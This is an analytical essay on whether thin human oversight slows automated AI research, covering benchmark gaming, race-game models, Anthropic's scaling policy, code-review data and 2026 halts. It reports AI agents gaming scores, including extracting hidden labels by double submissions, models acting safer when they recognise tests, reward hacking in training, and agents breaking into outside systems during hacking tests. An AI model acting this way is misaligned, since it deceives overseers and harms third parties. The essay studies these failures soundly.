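Lermen assumes that a model can't fake high performance on capability benchmarks. Tom Reed (2026), formerly of the research organisation GovAI, gives reasons to doubt this in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that AI researchers shut inside a data centre would improve their systems against benchmarks and only seem to approach general superhuman ability. He notes that maintainers of the software in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the AI fixes that its automatic grader accepts.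 A model that passes 80% of the problems might then solve only a little over 40% to a maintainer's satisfaction. Maintainers may reject a working fix because it is badly written, so the rejected fixes aren't necessarily wrong, but even for code, passing the test clearly doesn't mean a fix is good enough to use.

Reed's main claim is about abilities outside computing, such as running a company, where the data to practise on don't exist yet. He treats code as an exception, and speeding up AI research takes mostly code and experiments, so his argument doesn't count against much of the capability advantage. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he extends the argument to AI research itself, which he thinks depends on skills that people learn only from experience, such as research taste and running huge computing clusters. Tom Davidson of the research organisation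 Forethought is more optimistic. He argues that if an AI system could master its own research and also quickly learn unrelated skills, such as practising law, it would probably have found a way of learning that carries over between fields.

Wen and colleagues saw agents get misleading scores in several ways. On the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding data, they grouped solutions by the AI model that had written them and learned which groups tended to be correct. They also tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and trained the next one from it. Some agents extracted hidden answers by submitting their predictions twice with a single one changed. The version that scored higher revealed the correct label for that example. They used this method on the five examples they were least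 sure of.

The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks. Patching the set-up led the agents to new tricks, and limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues' remedy is to test the finished methods on data the agents have never had access to. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

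People are therefore still needed to build and repair tests, even for work that a test can settle. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for training AI models. He told Transformer that expertise limits how fast his company can work. For instance, it needs people who are good at attacking AI systems to build tasks that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few people have that skill. Unlike the need for review, this need grows with the number of problems rather than the number of results. One test, for example, served Wen and colleagues' nine agents for 800 hours.

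Gaming also affects capability and safety work differently. A developer that trusts an inflated capability score has reason to look for the cause when its next model disappoints it and its customers, but one that trusts an inflated safety score may notice nothing until something goes wrong.

### Safety work that has a score

The weak-to-strong study is alignment research, and its results were scored. Anthropic went further in August 2026 by giving automated researchers ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time. Claude found methods that improved the target benchmark for all ten without making the model less capable. For deception, it closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, while human researchers closed 20%. Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours.

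Anthropic tried to guard against the gaming that Wen and colleagues had found. The best methods also worked on alignment benchmarks that Claude had not seen, and in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long hostile conversations with a model. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used to develop them. On this point the evidence is better than the weak-to-strong study's, but all of it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

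These results refute a simple version of Lermen's argument, in which alignment research gives agents nothing to optimise. But an agent can close a gap only after someone has identified a failure and built a benchmark for it. That excludes failures nobody has thought of, as well as the conceptual questions, where there is no gap to close.

The safety scores may also be wrong because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Lermen cites Anthropic's own examination of Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of that awareness in 29%. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved modestly more often. A method that taught a model to recognise tests better would raise its safety scores, even on withheld benchmarks,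 without making it safer. This problem hardly affects capability tests. On a mathematics test, for example, a model still has to find the answer even if it knows it is being tested.

So the imbalance probably holds for only some safety work. Agents can speed up work on known, measurable failures about as well as they speed up capability work, but people still have to search for unknown failures and judge whether a good score means a safe model.

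### A change that helps every score and that nobody understands

Suppose an agent proposes a change to how a developer trains its next model. Every benchmark rises, including the safety ones, but nobody at the company can explain why. Limited human oversight is least likely to slow progress by itself in a case like this, because the developer has strong evidence that the change is good and may adopt it without understanding it.

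The developer might lose a training run if the gain isn't real. It can avoid most of that risk by trying the change on benchmarks the agent never saw and on larger models. Those trials take computing power but little human time. If the change passes them all, the developer has about as much reason to keep it as it has to keep many methods its own researchers invented. AI researchers often adopt a technique because it works and explain it later, if at all.

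A developer that adopts a change it doesn't understand would also lose some ability to foresee where the change will fail. When Wen and colleagues' method did nothing for Sonnet 4, they could trace the failure to a weak signal in the base model because they knew the method relied on that signal. With an opaque change, they would have seen only the failure. A developer can still find which change caused a fault without understanding the change. If it has adopted sixteen opaque changes since its last sound model and one of them caused the fault, it can remove half of them, see whether the fault persists, and repeat with the half that contains the faulty change. Four trials are enough. But the search can give the wrong answer if two changes cause the fault together, and each trial takes a lot of compute if the fault appears only in the largest models. These burdens fall on the developer itself,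 which would reasonably weigh them against a gain it already has.

Changes that no benchmark measures are more worrying. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Lermen notes that researchers have already trained models to reason in internal numbers instead of words, and that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt such a method. Scores could rise across the board while people lost the ability to read how the model reaches its decisions, and the developer would see no loss when deciding whether to keep the change. If that model then did the developer's research, its overseers would have less evidence for judging every later result.

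If the safety scores rose because the model had become better at recognising tests, the developer would see the same thing as if the model had become safer.

A developer that rejects the change therefore gives up a measured gain to avoid a loss it mostly can't measure. Expert review would be most useful in this case, but the developer has the least incentive to wait for it. Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear if agents are rewarded only for results, and they suggest also training agents to produce ideas that people can follow. This would make review easier but would mean passing over some methods that work. It would also reward agents for explanations that people find clear, which can still be wrong.

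## Why one careful developer may not hold back the rest

When a developer turns down a gain it can't explain, a competitor may accept it. The rule for when skipping a check is worthwhile assumed that a developer had no competitors, so it lost nothing by dropping a doubtful result. If a rival pulls ahead in the meantime, the developer loses ground whether it waits for the check or drops the result.

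Suppose a result has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, an error would lose the developer 3,000, and checking costs 200. A developer with no rivals would check it, because skipping the check loses 300 on average. If the delay also let a rival gain ground worth 150, checking would cost 350 in total and the developer would skip it. Rivalry can lead a developer to take such risks even when a mistake would be ruinous. If a developer with no rivals couldn't check some work, and using it unchecked would lose 1,100 on average, it would drop the work. With a rival, it would use the work if dropping it set it back by more than 1,100.

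### Three games between two developers

How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Three invented games show possible outcomes. In each, two equal developers decide at the same time whether to check everything before using it or skip the checks. If both check, each scores 3. A developer that checks while its rival skips scores 1, because it falls behind. The games differ only in the scores for skipping.

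| Game | A lone skipper gets | Two skippers get | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 4 | 2 each | Both skip |
| Trust game | 2.5 | 2 each | Both check or both skip |
| Self-enforcing game | 2.5 | 0.5 each | Both check |

The racing game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that skips checking gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival checks, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival skips. Both developers therefore skip and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both checked. A developer that checked anyway would get 1, and its rival would keep skipping.

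In the trust game, a developer does best by copying its rival. If the rival checks, the developer's payoff is 3 for checking and 2.5 for skipping. If the rival skips, the payoff is 1 for checking and 2 for skipping. If both check or both skip, neither has a reason to change on its own. Each will check only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to check.

In the self-enforcing game, checking gives a developer a higher payoff no matter what its rival does (3 rather than 2.5, or 1 rather than 0.5). People who expect limited oversight to slow AI research by itself have this situation in mind.

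The games differ in how much of the harm the skipper bears. Suppose every skipper in the racing game also loses 1.5 through its own mistakes. Its payoffs fall from 4 to 2.5 and from 2 to 0.5, which turns the racing game into the self-enforcing game. Any loss above 1 would do the same, because skipping gains a developer 1 whether or not its rival skips. If only a lone skipper loses 1.5, perhaps because its customers leave for the more careful company, the payoff for skipping alone falls to 2.5 and the payoff when both skip stays at 2, as in the trust game. None of the payoffs include the external cost, so two developers could still be in the racing game even if the result were a disaster for the public.

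Two rivals may also bear different amounts of harm from skipping checks. If one loses 1.5 whenever it skips and the other loses nothing, the first checks and gets 1 while the second skips and gets 4. The first developer keeps to the limit without anyone imposing it, but this doesn't slow the second.

The same two companies can even face different incentives for different kinds of work. Unchecked papers from agents doing open-ended research are currently worth so little that a developer gains nothing by using them, whatever its rival does. A training change that raises every benchmark but that nobody understands is closer to a race, because the developer that adopts it sees a gain and no loss.

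Repeating the racing game could give companies a reason to keep checking. A company that skips checks alone gains 1 at first. If its rival then skips in every later round, the first company gets 2 instead of 3 each time, so after two more rounds it is worse off than if it had kept checking. But the threat works only if the rival notices, and companies can't easily see whether a competitor checks its internal research. The threat also fails if one round decides the contest.

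### A race that one team wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest of that kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = capability − safety

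The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. Lower safety also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n among n equal teams. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

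s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams are completely safe, while five teams choose a safety of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so the danger it adds to its own AI seldom matters to it.

Teams that know more take more risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

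s = lead / e

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the second team, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose any higher safety, the second team would try.

The table gives the probability of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ at 2.

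| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. When μ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

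The scoring rule subtracts one unit of score for every unit of safety, so precautions always slow a team down, which is the point the two sides dispute. In a modified model where each unit of safety lowers the score by only k units, each team would choose s = μ/(k × e × n). With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 raises s from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. At k = 0.4 or less, every team is completely safe. If checks save a developer from building on wrong results, k could be zero or negative for some checks, and nobody would gain by skipping those.

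The model's most useful point for the opposing view is that teams cut corners even though the winner suffers the disaster as badly as everyone else, because losing the race hurts them too. The prospect of severe harm to itself is therefore not enough to make a developer careful if it thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad. However, the model leaves out any chance to learn, since the disaster comes only after someone has won. In reality, developers that skip checks run into bugs and failed experiments along the way, which may persuade some of them to check more.

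### What Anthropic will do if its rivals are careful

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 because it expected to face a race like this. The policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0.

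Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It replaced its general promise with three conditional ones.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
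|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safeguards, and delay until it can |
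| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Under the policy, a highly capable model is one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in a single year. Such a model may be close if METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, although METR's baseline may differ from the policy's.

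Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most likely. It promises to be careful if its rivals are careful, as a developer in the trust game would be anyway, or if it is too far ahead for their carelessness to matter. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It has kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what others do. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and by version 3.4 of its policy it had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises don't cover, though this is not a commitment to pause.

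Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards for future models and strengthens them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund already doubted the company would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

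The policy is good evidence that even a developer that worries about safety won't commit to stopping while others continue. But it concerns harm to the whole world, of which a developer bears only part. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would use a doubtful research result because a competitor might.

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark went further than the policy and wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought one company pausing alone would mostly change who led. They also called the incentive to defect quietly from a joint pause "enormous", because whoever continued could take the lead.

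Developers in all three games would like both sides to check, so Anthropic's willingness doesn't reveal which game it is in. A developer in the racing game could make the same offer, wait for its rival to slow down, and then skip its own checks to get the payoff of 4. Rivals need verification before they can rely on such an offer. Some observers also doubted Anthropic's motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the company had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing a week earlier, and that critics had accused it of using safety as a way to compete.

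Anthropic has since accepted some delay on its own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company introduced a 14-day wait in November before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. The gap is what one would expect from a company that would accept some delay alone and more if its rivals did the same.

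### Whether a lead buys time to check

A developer that is well ahead can check its work and still finish first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is completely safe once its lead is at least equal to e, the level of enmity between teams. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead relies on the same idea.

The leading developer's advantage tends to be smaller when there are more competitors. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the average gap between the best team and the next is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Extra checking also reduces a lead over time. Suppose a developer is six months ahead but takes six weeks longer than its rival over each new model because it checks more. After four models it is about two weeks ahead, and it then has to choose between keeping its checks and keeping its lead.

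Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. He still thinks a leader does more good, because it can pull other companies more strongly towards better practices. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, a leader can sometimes afford restraint, but this is the company's own account of its record.

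### Whether customers and recruits punish carelessness

Companies also compete on reliability, so a developer that skips checks may lose customers. In the games, this loss falls on a developer that skips checks alone, and if it is large enough, it turns the racing game into the trust game. It doesn't produce the self-enforcing game, because when every developer skips checks, customers have no careful company to switch to. Customers also judge only the products they use and can't see whether a developer checks its internal research.

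Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. His evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't say how many companies went on to adopt a practice that slowed them down.

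The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. This could mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. A rival can also adopt the practices that recruits ask about and leave its research checks unchanged, because people who haven't worked there can't compare those checks.

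### Whether fear of a race creates one

In the trust game, two developers that would both rather check can end up skipping because neither is confident enough that the other will check. If each puts the chance that its rival checks at 60%, checking is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and skipping is worth 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3. Both skip, and each takes the other's skipping as proof that it was right to worry. At 70%, checking would be worth 2.4 and skipping 2.35, so both would check.

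Public warnings about a race could therefore help start one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of a situation that, by its own account, hadn't arisen. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself so that it can lead on safety. He thinks the hope of leading on safety doesn't justify this, because he considers Anthropic's standards far too low and because Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

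This objection applies only if developers are in the trust game. In the racing game, each developer would skip checking even if it were certain that the other checked, so reassurance would change nothing. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out fear, because every team in it correctly anticipates how the others will behave.

What developers learn about one another could therefore make them more careful or less careful. In the trust game, evidence that a rival checks its work makes it safer for a developer to check its own. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, evidence of how capable the rivals are usually increases the danger to every team. Competitors can learn about Anthropic's capability from METR's estimate of how fast its models are improving, but they can't learn from it how much of its work the company checks.

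## What AI developers did as oversight fell behind

Outsiders can't see how much of a developer's work anyone checks, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal about how they review code, how they test models, and times they stopped work. Most of this is self-reported, but it allows a rough test of both views at the companies with the strongest reasons to move fast.

### Which changes a person still reads

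Anthropic's automated reviewer uses several Claude agents to check a proposed code change in parallel. They look for bugs, check their findings to filter out false alarms, and post the rest as comments. Anthropic runs it on nearly every pull request, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a version for customers. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs it missed.

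The best evidence on missed bugs is Anthropic's estimate that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of those behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had already missed those bugs, so the figure measures what the reviewer adds to human checking, not how well it would replace it. If engineers catch 80 of 100 bugs and Claude catches a third of the other 20, about 13 reach users. If Claude worked alone and caught a third of those 20 but only 60 of the 80 that engineers find, about 33 would reach users, compared with 20 if engineers worked alone. Anthropic's estimate therefore supports adding the reviewer, but a decision to drop human review would need an estimate of the share of all bugs that Claude catches alone.

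The tool cannot approve a change, which Anthropic calls "still a human call". In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes that an internal version of Claude now merges more than half of all code, while engineers set the direction and keep "owning final approval". Both statements can be true without an engineer reading every change. An engineer can own the approval of a batch of changes that Claude wrote, reviewed and merged, and still not open most of them. Anthropic hasn't said which changes a person must read before they merge.

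Remarks by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that people there read less and less of the code their AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects several of these remarks. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, placed the company on the third step of a ladder of AI adoption, where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. He said Anthropic was pushing toward the fourth step, where Claude would start most of the agents itself. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so of models earlier. These are individual remarks,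 but they come from people in a position to know.

Anthropic can defend some of this shift with data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which people had to approve or refuse an agent's commands. They caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check called auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. People stopped six commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share to 89.6%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone in the company uses auto mode.

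Anthropic was testing its own tool, and people are about least likely to pay attention when clicking through a stream of permission requests. A dangerous command is also easier for a machine to recognise than an experiment that supports the wrong conclusion. With those caveats, the result fits the model of a developer that skips a human check because it catches too little to be worth doing. It would be odd to call this a failure of oversight, since the machine did the checking better than people did.

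### What public code shows

Outside researchers can't see the companies' private code, but they can inspect open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of submission, even if the reviewer only approved it without comment. They identified AI-written changes by traces that coding tools leave, such as a line crediting the tool as co-author.

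People kept reviewing about 80% of the changes that carried no sign of AI. They usually reviewed a smaller share of AI changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. These figures count every pull request equally, so the repositories that merge the most have the most weight. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared. In February 2026, for instance, people reviewed 79.8% of non-AI changes and 61.9% of AI changes by the simple count, but 76.3% and 74.6% by the weighted one. Projects with many contributors apparently review AI code about as often as other code, and the unreviewed AI changes seem to cluster in projects that merge a lot for their size.

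Review fell most for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% by the spring of 2026. Among repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to around 40%. The researchers defined the group by volume alone and did not check how the accounts produced their code, so it is unclear whether each account was one person directing many agents, as the label suggests.

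The monthly totals and review rates in the study give approximate counts of the changes that nobody but the author looked at.

| | March 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 18,162 | 47,006 |
| Share with a human review | 77% | 72% |
| No human review, high-volume accounts | about 390 | about 4,370 |
| No human review, all other accounts | about 3,830 | about 9,010 |

The share with a review fell by only five percentage points, but the number without one more than tripled. High-volume accounts were responsible for over 40% of the increase. Part of the increase came from new projects, because the number of active repositories in the sample roughly doubled over the two years.

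Reviewers also left fewer comments per line on the code they did read. In early 2024 they left about one comment for every 250 lines of non-AI code. By June 2026 the rate was about one for every 550 lines of code with no trace of AI and one for every 700 lines of AI code. Meanwhile the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying the two changes suggests that comments per contributor rose by a third at most, which is roughly what one would expect if reviewers spread the same hours over nearly three times the code. The comparison is loose because the comment rates also cover occasional contributors.

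Public repositories are weak evidence about the leading companies, however. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end, whereas Anthropic attributes over 80% of its merged code to Claude. Some tools leave no trace, and a common way of merging code erases the traces left by others. The group without signs of AI must therefore contain a lot of AI code, which may be why its comment rate fell toward that of the AI group. Companies also keep private the code that trains their best models and the records of their experiments. The study supports the claim that human attention per line is falling across the field, but it doesn't show how far it has fallen at Anthropic or OpenAI.

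### What developers could vouch for

Before a developer relies on a new model, it also tests the model for dangerous abilities and writes up the results. In a May 2026 review, METR assessed one such document, the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about whether its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe by this route from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

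Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey asking its staff how useful Opus 4.6 was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes the survey's sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and its reliance on people's estimates of their own productivity, which earlier METR research had found unreliable. Anthropic reached the right answer without verifying it. That did no harm in this case, but the same method would have offered little protection if the answer had been wrong.

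The tests have since become less informative. In its August report, Anthropic said its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but it lowered its confidence in that judgement. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer showed improvements in the models. When this happens, a developer is less able to measure its models' abilities just as they become more important to its decisions.

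Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also notes that the August document covers Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic plans to use only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Customers can't report faults in a model they don't use, so the company's own checks have to find them. The August document also includes an assessment of its reasoning by Claude, which belongs to the family of models under review. Claude criticised the document, so the assessment was more than a formality. But a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance had the power to ask for an outside review and had not done so.

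### The month when Anthropic stopped adding training tasks

The clearest case of a developer stopping because it ran out of oversight happened at Anthropic in the spring. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many simulated tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Each task and its scoring rule make up an environment. If nobody checks an environment and its scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit the loophole instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

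Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that in February the company noticed Mythos Preview had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and discarded three days of training. By spring it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each, and flawed environments accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because a model could learn to hide its reasoning.

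In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the system while environment owners tested and repaired their environments. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and put them back only after repair. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run.

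The freeze fits the view that limited oversight slows progress by itself, since flawed environments were making Anthropic's own models worse. An experiment published with the post suggests that this harm can be large. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that had loopholes. In simulations, the trained model tampered with its own reward and attacked outside systems to finish its tasks. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better. Flawed environments were far more concentrated in the experiment than in ordinary training, so the results don't show what would happen if one in ten were flawed.

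But Anthropic had used the flawed environments until their effects showed. It had known of reward hacking since early 2025, when it caught the problem in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, yet it kept producing more environments. The freeze also applied to changes, and Anthropic doesn't say that it stopped training. The extra month of checking didn't fix everything either. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. Lermen expects this of anyone who watches a competent automated process, because people double-check less once the first few results turn out fine.

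Anthropic made a similar choice about security the same month, when it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Like the software firms that shifted programmers into review, Anthropic added capacity by taking people from other work, and it accepted slower product development as a result.

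### What stopped after the break-ins

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a narrower way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

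A separate finding prolonged the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance, a level that its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, calls Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it tried smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements took effect. Four days later the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

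OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests, and it reported them on 30 July. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners and, briefly, those it ran itself. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but a person still had to review some environments.

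| Developer and halt | What set it off | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Training environments outran the checks on them | Changes to production environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
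| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |

Both companies present these halts as their own decisions. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay Astra. Outsiders still played a part. Hugging Face was the victim of one break-in, and a British government institute reported another. Publicity may also have meant that harm to others hurt the developers too, because their customers and regulators were now watching.

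The Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework triggered part of the August slowdown. The threshold resembles an imposed limit, but OpenAI wrote the policy and can rewrite it. The company also acknowledged that it needed an approach going beyond the framework, so the halt did not simply follow from a rule it had set in advance.

### Safeguards that existed but didn't cover research

The summer's break-ins happened where each company had checked least. OpenAI retested its safeguards and concluded that those protecting its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it had not applied them to this part of its research. Its monitoring had focused on agents that staff used internally and on training runs for its leading models, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run that used tools.

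Anthropic had a similar gap. It says outside partners ran many of its hacking tests because they could offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. For most such tests, Anthropic had done only automated reviews of a sample of the records, after the fact. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its incidents only because of a review prompted by another company's trouble, and he asks whether it would notice worse ones. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour.

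If limited human oversight slows AI progress by itself, it should pressure companies to check the research they keep internal. Before July, that pressure had not been enough to make OpenAI extend its existing safeguards.

### From stopping to monitoring

OpenAI ended its pause by expanding automatic monitoring, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step, and more powerful AI investigators examine whatever looks suspicious. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff from the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

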